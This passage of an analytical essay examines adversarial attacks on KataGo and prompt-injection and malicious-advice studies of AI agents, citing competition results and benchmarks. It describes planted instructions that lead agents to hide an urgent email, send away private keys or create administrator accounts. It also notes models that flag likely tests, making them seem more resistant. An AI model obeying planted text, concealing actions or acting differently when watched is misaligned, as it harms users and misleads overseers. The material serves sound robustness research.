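More search gives only limited help, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It can find a capture three moves away by playing the moves out, but when the capture is further off, the network rates the ring as safe in most of the positions along the way, and the search mostly explores other moves. The adversary's training seems to have taken advantage of this. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.4 when KataGo used little search and 8.4 when it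 used 10 million visits. They also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Why such a strong program miscounts

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post and was over 70% confident in its general outline. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in layers. In each layer, every point receives information only from the points right next to it, so information from across the board has to pass from neighbor to neighbor, one layer at a time.

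Suppose the network learns to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. This gives the right answer for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again. It might count 16 liberties for a ring that has 8, making the ring seem far too safe to need defending.

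The network could avoid the mistake by tracking which stones it had already counted, but that would use more of its capacity. Self-play rarely rewarded that use of capacity, because by Wu's estimate large rings that matter occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. They are so rare in professional play that commentators consider them newsworthy. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

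Some evidence suggests that the ring itself causes KataGo's misjudgement. Wu reports that the error disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues found that changing one stone's colour could break a ring and greatly alter KataGo's evaluation while hardly affecting the real state of the game.

If Wu is right, KataGo had a concept of liberties, but it was slightly different from ours and gave the same answers on nearly every board KataGo had encountered. Fooled image classifiers may also have concepts slightly different from ours, but the rules of Go define exactly what a liberty is, so we can say that KataGo's count was wrong.

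Wu's explanation combines two causes, the network's step-by-step design and the scarcity of rings in training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested the first in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program based on a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. With 32,768 visits per move, the program played at about the level of top humans. Even with twice as many visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary the researchers had adapted to it. The original adversary, which had never played this program, also won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

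Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its errors. That fits the other half of Wu's explanation. If large rings rarely come up, a transformer may be no more likely than a convolutional network to learn to count them properly. Wu had said that he had no idea how a transformer would do. Nobody has yet confirmed the double counting by tracing it inside the network, although Wang and colleagues found parts of a late layer that respond very differently when a ring is complete.

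### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained rings. Within months the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new version of KataGo, after which the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. The first was this one, after KataGo had received much more of the same training. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was the vision transformer. *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a 2024 Scientific American news report on an early version of the study, said that new attacks beat these defences 91%, 81% and 78% of the time respectively. The final paper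 contains the same figures, but they come from tests with very different amounts of search.

| Defence | Best-known result for the attacker | Defender's visits per move | Other results for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | 91% | 512 | 56% at 65,536 visits, with a different attack on a later version |
| Nine-round arms race | 81% | 512 | 4% at 4,096 visits with the same attack; 42% at 65,536 with another |
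| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | 2.5% at 512 visits for the original, unadapted adversary |

At 512 visits KataGo is well above human level, so the 91% and 81% are win rates against a superhuman player. But the drop from 81% to 4% shows that the arms race gave considerable protection against that attack when KataGo had more time to search. The 42% came from the last adversary in the arms race, which took much more computing power to train.

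In the attack behind the 91% figure, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network receives a marker for moves that this rule forbids, so the information it needed was available. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing by giving away the stones.

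All the other successful attacks in the table are variations on the ring. The arms race is the most informative test. By the end of it, KataGo had trained against nine adversaries that all captured rings, and it could beat every one of them. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, made a long ring with many loose stones around it and won 81% of games at 512 visits. To a person, these rings differ only slightly, and the defence is about equally easy.

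KataGo had plenty of experience with rings and still learned to handle them one variety at a time. This pattern counts most heavily against KataGo under Chollet's definition of intelligence, on which a system should gain general skill from limited experience. However, the results don't show that the weakness is permanent. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they think a fully robust program might come from training on a large enough collection of attacks, or from methods that generalise better from a few attacks.

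### Is KataGo superhuman?

Marcus had wondered since 2016 whether AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol that year, deeply understood Go or relied on massive data "without true depth". In *David beats Go-liath*, he took Pelrine's 14–1 result as confirmation of his suspicion. He thinks the result shows that a program can look excellent after training on an immense amount of data and still fail to extend what it knows to new circumstances. He also quotes Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2023 study, who told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

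Other people close to the research kept the word "superhuman" but qualified it. Adam Gleave, who led the later study, told Scientific American that his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". This distinction between average-case and worst-case performance describes the results well. It is also compatible with Marcus's point, since a program with a faulty concept can win nearly all its ordinary games if those games rarely test the concept.

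The LessWrong post made a stronger claim in its title. Its author had been certain that strong Go programs would have robustly learned the game's basic concepts, such as liberties, because there are so few. A commenter objected that the title was misleading, since people had merely carried out a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found using a lot of computing power. The author replied that preparing with a computer is normal in chess. If someone used a computer to find a flaw in an opening that Magnus Carlsen likes, and then beat him with it, we would say that the person had won.

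That shows who deserves the credit, but it does not show that there are no superhuman Go programs. People who call KataGo superhuman usually mean that it beats the best humans in ordinary play, and Pelrine's games are consistent with that. The games refute a stronger claim that people had often taken for granted, that no human could beat such a program under any conditions.

Marcus's argument also combines two claims, that KataGo had an unreliable concept of liberties and that it has no deep knowledge of Go. The evidence for the first is very good, because a single stone can make the error appear or disappear, but it doesn't establish the second. Professionals learn from KataGo's judgement of positions that don't involve rings, and shallow memorisation would not explain how it outplays them in positions no one has seen before.

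### A champion's win in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo by two games to one, starting each game with two stones already on the board. He had this head start because, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains, people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. He also had far more time, five hours a game against 20 seconds a move for KataGo, according to the website Live in the Future.

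Frank Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the match in August. Morse puts the value of the two stones at about 18 points. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, so he gave back only about 7 of those points over the whole game, which Morse calls "absolutely absurd". Another top program, FineArt, wins roughly 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. Morse thinks KataGo's settings partly explain the result, because the organisers had not turned on the aggressive style it can use when giving a handicap.

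Shin exploited a different weakness in KataGo from the ring. In the second game, KataGo steered towards an extremely complicated corner sequence, which would have been very hard for anyone meeting it for the first time. Shin had memorised the sequence and learned the right answers from KataGo's own analysis. KataGo's model of its opponents doesn't account for the possibility that a human has memorised an opening, but only a player of enormous skill could have turned that weakness into a win.

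Lantz asked whether the ring had played any part in the match. Morse said that it had not, that using it "would have been lame", and that it would no longer work because the most obvious attacks are "sort of patched". This is compatible with the results of Tseng and colleagues, whose defended programs beat the attacks they had trained on but lost to newly trained adversaries. The newest version of KataGo in those tests dates from May 2024, and Morse does not mention anyone training a new adversary against the 2026 version. So an amateur using the old attack would probably lose to KataGo today, but an attacker with the computing power to train a new adversary might still win.

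Morse also doubts that such attacks reveal anything special about machines. He believes KataGo has many other patterns of error, and that the ring became famous because it was easy to understand. He says anyone who hunted for mistakes in Shin's play would find them too, since KataGo is "just a Go player", though a very good one.

Every player makes mistakes, but some mistakes take more skill to exploit than others. The LessWrong author expects that Carlsen has flaws that only a top grandmaster could exploit. KataGo's flaw let a program of novice strength win nearly every game. A human champion who lost a ring-shaped group this way would also remember it, but KataGo was frozen and could not learn from its losses, so it lost the same way a thousand times.

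Still, the comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo. The adversary trained on about a million games, most of them against fixed versions of KataGo. Nobody can play a million games against an unchanging copy of Shin Jinseo, or look up his expected reply to any position, so we don't know what a similar search would find in a person.

### From one game to general intelligence

KataGo only plays Go, so it isn't generally intelligent by any of the usual definitions. Its defeats therefore can't directly refute the premise that a generally intelligent system can usually tell when someone is leading it astray. Someone who accepts the premise can say that KataGo lost because it is narrow.

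The case does refute an assumption that makes the premise attractive, which is that a system far better than people at a task could not fall for a trick that a beginner at that task would see through. If this assumption fails in Go, where one might most expect it to hold, then a stupid-looking blunder is a poor guide to a system's capability. Tseng and colleagues give several reasons why Go should favour the defender. The programs are much further above human level than most other AI systems, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and playing well does not inherently conflict with resisting attack. Chatbots are harder to defend in the last two respects, because a user can type anything and a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

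Gleave therefore told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, they have little prospect of fixing jailbreaks in the near term. His inference is about how hard it is to make AI systems robust, and it would hold whether or not chatbots are intelligent.

The probabilistic version of the argument depends on what share of highly capable systems are easy to derail. Go programs show that some are, but not what share, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, also misjudge rings, but they learned through much the same kind of self-play as KataGo, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

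The diagnostic version of the argument is the strongest. Researchers found a specific error, could switch it on and off by moving or recolouring a stone, and showed that it persisted after considerable corrective training. Few claims that an AI system lacks a concept are this well supported. But the diagnosis covers one concept in one game, and a similar diagnosis of a chatbot would need its own equally careful study.

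A more general system could also resist the attack. Tseng and colleagues point out that people understand the ring attack well enough to tell a novice how to defend against it. KataGo cannot use such advice, because its network takes in only the board, the recent moves and the rules of the game. It could be corrected only by training on more games. A system that understood both Go and language could read a description of the attack before playing, notice that an opponent in a hopeless position was surrounding the system's stones, and count the liberties again.

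## AI agents hijacked by planted instructions

Unlike KataGo, which could not read a warning about the ring attack, an agent built on a language model can read warnings and usually knows a good deal about fraud and computer security. Agents therefore allow a better test of the main reply to the argument from manipulation, that capability and robustness are separate properties. If they are separate, a model's score on ordinary ability tests should poorly predict how well it resists attack. But more capable models should be clearly harder to hijack if premise 2 is right and resistance comes with general intelligence.

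Prompt injection suits this test because the attacker and the user want different things, so it is usually clear when an agent has gone wrong. In one scenario from a recent competition, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. An attacker has sent one of the emails, which contains instructions for the assistant. If the attack works, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

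### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan AI ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition, with several AI developers and with British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

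Participants hijacked every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four trial scenarios. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

The attackers had more information than real attackers usually have. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. A stranger who sends someone an email rarely knows what the recipient's assistant is working on or which tools it has. The organisers also switched off the extra filters that some companies put around their models, and ran most of the models without step-by-step reasoning. But an attacker could plant only one piece of text and could not follow up on the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues treat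 the rates as an upper limit for one-shot attacks like these, not as an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

The competition also showed that some models are consistently harder to hijack than others. The researchers took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A model's resistance is therefore stable enough to compare with its capability.

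Many of the successes were also variations on a few ideas. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The 8,648 successes are therefore much weaker evidence than 8,648 different weaknesses would be.

### How well capability predicts resistance

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores (r = −0.31), and differences in scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates. If the two were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3).

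This does not show that capability and resistance are unrelated. With 13 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for r runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, which is compatible with a strong tendency for more capable models to resist better, no tendency, or a mild opposite one. A correlation of −0.31 would need about 40 models to pass the usual test of statistical significance. These calculations also treat the models as independent, but the 13 came from only nine developers. Most of the models were fairly capable, and a narrow range of capability can hide a relationship. For example, height matters in basketball, but it would poorly predict scoring among professional players because nearly all of them are tall.

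Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, resistance rose with capability. The success rate was 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the largest. Amazon's two models followed the same pattern. Models from one company probably share much of their training, so comparing them isolates the effect of capability better, and these comparisons suggest that capability helps. But the differences within the Claude family are much smaller than the gap between Haiku and Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

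An earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, led to a similar conclusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. More capable models were somewhat more resistant overall, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on ability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

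In that competition, attacks by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for planted instructions. The two kinds of attack were tested in different scenarios, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that agents were particularly bad at distinguishing outside material from the user's instructions. These rates can't be compared with the Arena's, because the two competitions used different scenarios and counted attempts differently.

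In *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested a wider range of models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4. They gave 19 models 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, and planted instructions in material the agents would come across. In 26,220 runs without defences, the attacks' average success rate was 19.6%. The correlation between the attack success rate and models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28.

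Even this weak correlation may be partly due to the choice of data. The published comparison plots 16 of the models and leaves out GPT-5, which was highly capable but easier to hijack than average. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate of all at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this figure does not show robustness, because a cost limit cut many of its runs short. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, which was more resistant than average, and that omission makes the correlation weaker.

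Model size did not reliably predict vulnerability either. Among Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma models, the larger of the two tested was harder to hijack. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the larger ones were easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against the smallest, 20.9% against the middle one and 25.7% against the largest, although the smallest was also the newest.

### Different attacks, different correlations

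Some people argue that a real superintelligence would not fall for simple adversarial attacks, so the problem will disappear as AI improves. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) say they think nobody should accept this or several other arguments about robustness without measurement. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 ability tests, then compared those scores with the models' results on six robustness tests.

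The results depended on the kind of attack. More capable models did better on tests with misleading questions or altered wording, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.82, but they did somewhat worse on three sets of jailbreaks. A positive number in the table means that more capable models resisted better, which reverses the signs that the Arena and INFUSE reported.

| Study | Models | Measure of capability | What the models had to resist | Correlation |
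|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | Science questions | Planted instructions | 0.31 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 16 | Academic knowledge and reasoning | Planted instructions | 0.28 |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | Twelve tests combined | Misleading or altered text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | Twelve tests combined | Jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |

The models in *Safetywashing* are old, and developers have since put much more effort into preventing jailbreaks, but the pattern still makes sense. Misleading wording makes a question harder to understand, and more capable models understand more. A model can understand a jailbreak and still go along with it, and a weak model may seem to resist one partly because it can't produce the harmful answer. Planted instructions fall in between, because resisting them takes both the understanding to work out who wrote the text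 and a disposition to ignore a stranger's orders.

In the probabilistic version of the argument, correlations as weak as 0.3 mean that learning that a model is easy to hijack should only slightly change an estimate of its other abilities. Defenders of premise 2 can reply that vigilance is part of general intelligence and that a science test doesn't measure it. That may be right, but then vigilance has to be an additional requirement, because a high score on the other tests does little to guarantee it.

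### When following instructions well is a weakness

The idea that greater ability might make a model easier to hijack goes back to the first experiments on prompt injection. In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) describe work they did in 2022 on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, and several other models. They concluded that larger models were easier to hijack because they were better at following instructions. A model has to be "smart enough" to follow arbitrary instructions before it can follow the wrong ones. If a system can only translate, for example, it will probably just translate an order to do something else.

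GPT-2 was hard to hijack because it was bad at following instructions from anyone. The researchers' figures support this explanation better than the claim about size. Attacks that tried to replace the model's task succeeded 24% of the time against Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, and 8% of the time against the older GPT-2. But they succeeded 26% of the time against Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3, which the researchers list as less than a quarter of the size of GPT-2.

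All the correlations above could be misleading, because vulnerability might first rise with capability, as models become able to follow instructions, and then fall, as they learn whose instructions to follow. A straight-line correlation across both stages could be close to zero even if capability strongly affected vulnerability in each. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a curve, but it would explain why early models seemed to become more vulnerable as they became more capable, while the Claude models in the Arena became less vulnerable.

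GPT-5's results in INFUSE show that an agent can be both obedient and competent. Attackers succeeded in 26.3% of its runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 often took the planted instructions for a legitimate part of the job and carried them out with the rest. The mistake is partly understandable, because software projects are full of files with instructions on what to install and in what order, and an agent that ignored them all would be useless. But some of the planted instructions were to send away private keys or create new administrator accounts, which a competent engineer would question wherever they appeared.

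### Training, reminders and longer reasoning

Comparisons between models can't establish what causes resistance, because models differ in many ways. Experiments that change one thing about a single model provide better evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama with versions given extra training against prompt injection, called Meta-SecAlign. The training cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 11.5% for the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the model with 70 billion. Without the training, the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one, despite having almost nine times as many parameters. However, Dziemian and colleagues place the trained 70-billion-parameter model among the open models that were generally less robust in the Arena, where people could look for new attacks.

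A reminder to follow only the user can make hijacking much less likely. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models on tasks and attacks where they were especially vulnerable. Telling each model to follow only the user's original instruction, and repeating this after every step, cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A few sentences could hardly have taught the models to tell the user's instruction from a stranger's, so they must already have had much of that ability. This weakens any claim that they lack the concept altogether. The reminder made one model considerably worse at its ordinary work and another considerably better. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the Go experiments show that a defence can become much less effective when an attacker adapts to it.

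The software around a model also affects whether attacks succeed. The researchers repeated attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent program from their main tests, using the same models in two commercial programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of this drop is to be expected, because the researchers had picked attacks that had succeeded once, and a repeated attack often fails even in identical conditions. But if the programs account for much of the rest, an attack success rate describes the whole system and can change while the model's intelligence stays the same.

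More reasoning helps models resist planted instructions in some conditions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied how much 12 open models could reason before answering. In one test, the material contained an unrelated instruction that the models had been told to ignore. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, ignored it about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues think the extra reasoning helped the models notice and apply the rule to ignore such instructions.

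Longer reasoning made little difference when the user asked directly for something harmful. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are more ambiguous than planted instructions. This fits Millière's view that models have trouble when norms conflict, since a clear rule about whose instructions to follow leaves a model less to weigh when it meets planted text. The test with planted instructions was also fairly easy, because nobody was searching for text that would defeat longer reasoning. In the 2025 competition, where people were searching for text that would defeat the models, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more resistant and hardly helped o3-mini.

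Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer and found that longer reasoning was more likely to contain content the model was supposed to avoid. This is a risk if an attacker can read the reasoning, or if an agent uses tools while it is still thinking.

### What repetition does to a small success rate

Even a success rate of 0.5% adds up over repeated attempts. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

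1 − 0.995ⁿ.

That comes to about 5% for 10 attempts, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. The chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, it passes 50% at the eighth.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some targets are much harder than others. Participants in the Arena made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly across the 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. In the other 24, the chance per attempt may have been far below 0.5%, so a thousand more attempts might all have failed.

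Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, shows the same effect. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would be practically certain, and eight attempts would be enough to reach the measured rate. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

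Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. People learn from failure and can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% average is therefore a poor guide to the chances of someone who already has such an attack. That average also includes clumsy attempts by beginners, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results.

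Repeated attempts can also be spread across many targets. A company may notice and block someone who sends its assistant a thousand suspicious emails. An attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand companies is harder to stop, and needs only one of the assistants to obey.

### What the newest models can do, and how often attackers succeed

Developers have made considerable progress since these competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model resisted planted instructions in 99.79% of attack queries, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI attributes the model's robustness to training against an automated attacker. Its internal tests use automated attacks from the same programme, so people who devise new attacks might succeed more often. Even at a 0.21% failure rate, an attacker making a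 thousand independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But across the company's own tests of agents under attack, Mythos 5 was only about as resistant as two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

The newest models also make such tests harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, flagged that they might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that is more careful when it detects signs of a test could look more resistant to planted instructions than it is.

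These weaknesses exist alongside very advanced abilities. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In the same month, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician at Anthropic had found the proof with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

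According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Despite this expertise, it still obeys a planted instruction about once in every 480 attack queries. Such comparisons only work within one model, so the 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 doesn't show how vulnerable the Claude model that worked on the proof was.

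These results also bear on premise 3, that today's systems often cannot tell when someone is leading them off their task. In the Arena, even the most vulnerable model withstood more than 90% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra withstood nearly all of the attacks in OpenAI's test. Premise 2 requires only that a generally intelligent system can tell "in most cases", and these models meet that standard if every attempt counts. The results look different if only attacks that have already worked on at least one model count. On a collection of those from the Arena, Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time and Qwen3 VL 53%. Whether an agent is "easily" hijacked therefore depends on whether the cases include every attack people try or only those that have worked before, and an attacker who can copy a successful attack has no reason to try the others.

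## AI agents that follow bad advice they can recognise as bad

A planted instruction works when an agent treats a stranger's order as part of its job. Agents can also go wrong by following advice they are free to ignore. An agent that shops, browses or reviews code for someone gets such advice from sellers, websites and other agents. Some of the advice is good, so the agent needs to sort the good from the bad. This takes epistemic vigilance, which cognitive scientists first described in people.

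### Vigilance in people

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and some speakers gain by lying. Vigilance, which Sperber and colleagues call the opposite of blind trust, is different from distrust. Someone walking down a crowded street trusts strangers not to collide with them, but still keeps some track of where everyone is going and pays closer attention to anyone who looks aggressive.

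Their account separates understanding a message from accepting it. Before accepting a claim, a listener can check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits with what the listener already believes. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the report. If a man who looks about 22 says he is 29, the listener believes him and corrects the guess. This checking takes little effort because the beliefs a listener needs to understand a remark are often the same ones that would show that it is false.

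On this account, vigilance partly consists of abilities that most people would count as intelligence, such as working out what others believe and want. But it also draws on a moral sense, and its parts develop at different ages, so it looks more like several skills than one. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already prefer information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Children did not understand until they were four that what a known liar tells them is false. They began to recognise lies from someone who intends to deceive them at about the same age, and kept improving for another two years.

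Vigilance also requires a listener to act on these judgements. Sperber and colleagues think that a message prompts people both to understand it and to check it, so a person who notices a reason for doubt will normally hesitate. That may be why premise 2 of the argument from manipulation seems natural. We expect anyone clever enough to recognise a bad suggestion to reject it. But a machine could recognise a bad suggestion without being in the habit of acting on that judgement.

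People are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training, but the risk to a liar's reputation gives them some protection. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners check what they say, a view he defends against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian. An AI agent that meets an anonymous adviser only once lacks this protection.

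### Helpful and malicious advisers

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Robinson, Oktar and colleagues tested whether agents can tell good advisers from bad ones. In the October 2026 revision, six models worked on three kinds of task, first alone and then with advice from another model. The researchers told the adviser either to help or to mislead.

In web navigation, the agent had to find something, such as a video game, without following links to scams or viruses. The researchers built these tasks from real malicious pages. In online commerce, the agent chose between listings for goods such as cars, tablets and games consoles. In code merging, it chose which of four proposed changes to add to a program, and some of the changes would have created security holes.

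The malicious adviser argued for its choices, often quite well. In one code-merging task, the safe change blocked any link that would send a user to an outside website after login. The adviser called this check "a paper shield" and gave plausible technical objections to it. In a shopping task, it recommended a classic car at about half the price of two of the others. The helpful adviser warned that the low price was itself a reason for caution.

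Working alone, the models had success rates ranging from 67.2% (Grok 4.5) to 74.4% (Gemini 3.6 Flash), with an average of 71.2%. The average rose to 91.1% with helpful advice and fell to 30.6% with malicious advice, which made every model worse at every kind of task.

| | Web navigation | Code merging | Online commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Success alone | 79.2% | 66.7% | 67.8% |
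| Success with malicious advice | 29.2% | 40.8% | 21.7% |
| Success with helpful advice | 83.3% | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| Average rating of the bad action | −0.62 | −0.32 | −0.48 |
| Average rating of the good action | +0.05 | +0.92 | +0.65 |

The classic-car task offered four deals. If that was typical, an agent picking at random would have chosen the best deal about 25% of the time, slightly more often than agents with a malicious adviser did.

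### Recognising bad advice without using the judgement

The ratings in the last two rows of the table are the most important result. Robinson and colleagues separately asked the models to rate, on a scale from −1 to 1, the actions the advisers wanted them to take. On average, the models gave −0.47 to the malicious adviser's actions and +0.54 to the helpful adviser's. All six models rated the bad actions significantly lower than the good ones. Robinson and colleagues conclude that an inability to judge where an action leads does not explain the models' lack of vigilance.

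This weakens premise 3, which says that today's systems often cannot tell when someone is leading them off their task. The models often could tell that an action was bad but took it anyway. Keeping the argument would require strengthening premise 2, so that a generally intelligent system must also act on what it can tell. That is harder to defend as part of a definition, since people regularly act against their better judgement.

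The ratings are limited evidence, though. In web navigation, the models rated even the good actions only +0.05 on average. They recognised that the bad links were dangerous but were not confident that the good ones were safe. The ratings also came from a separate question, so they do not show how a model regarded the bad action when it chose it. A model might rate a change to a program poorly when asked about it directly, then come to prefer the change after hearing a clever argument for it. In that case the adviser would have changed the model's judgement. The simplest reading of the result, however, is that the model ignored a judgement it still held, which philosophers would call a failure of performance rather than competence.

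Gemini 3.6 Flash separated good actions from bad most sharply, with average ratings of +0.89 and −0.65, and it also succeeded most often under malicious advice, at 46.7%. Better judgement may therefore help, although the other five models show no such pattern.

### A repair that makes the agent consult its own ratings

If an agent has a useful judgement but fails to use it, software can make the agent use it. Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", a procedure around the model that works roughly as follows.

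1. The adviser recommends an action.
2. The model rates how good the result of that action would be.
3. The harness uses the rating to update the probability that the adviser is helpful.
4. If the adviser now seems trustworthy enough, the agent takes the advice. Otherwise it relies on its own choice.

Step 3 updates the odds that the adviser is helpful using Bayes' rule, as in the probabilistic version of the argument. It multiplies those odds by the probability of such a rating if the adviser is helpful, divided by its probability if the adviser is malicious.

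Suppose an agent has no idea whether its adviser is helpful, so it starts with odds of 1 to 1. The adviser recommends a link, and the model rates it at about −0.5. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that 10% of a helpful adviser's suggestions get ratings this low, compared with 40% of a malicious adviser's. The odds that the adviser is helpful fall to 1 × 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, a probability of 20%. A second suggestion with the same low rating would lower it to about 6%. If the first suggestion had instead received a high rating, with the two percentages reversed, the probability would have risen to 80%.

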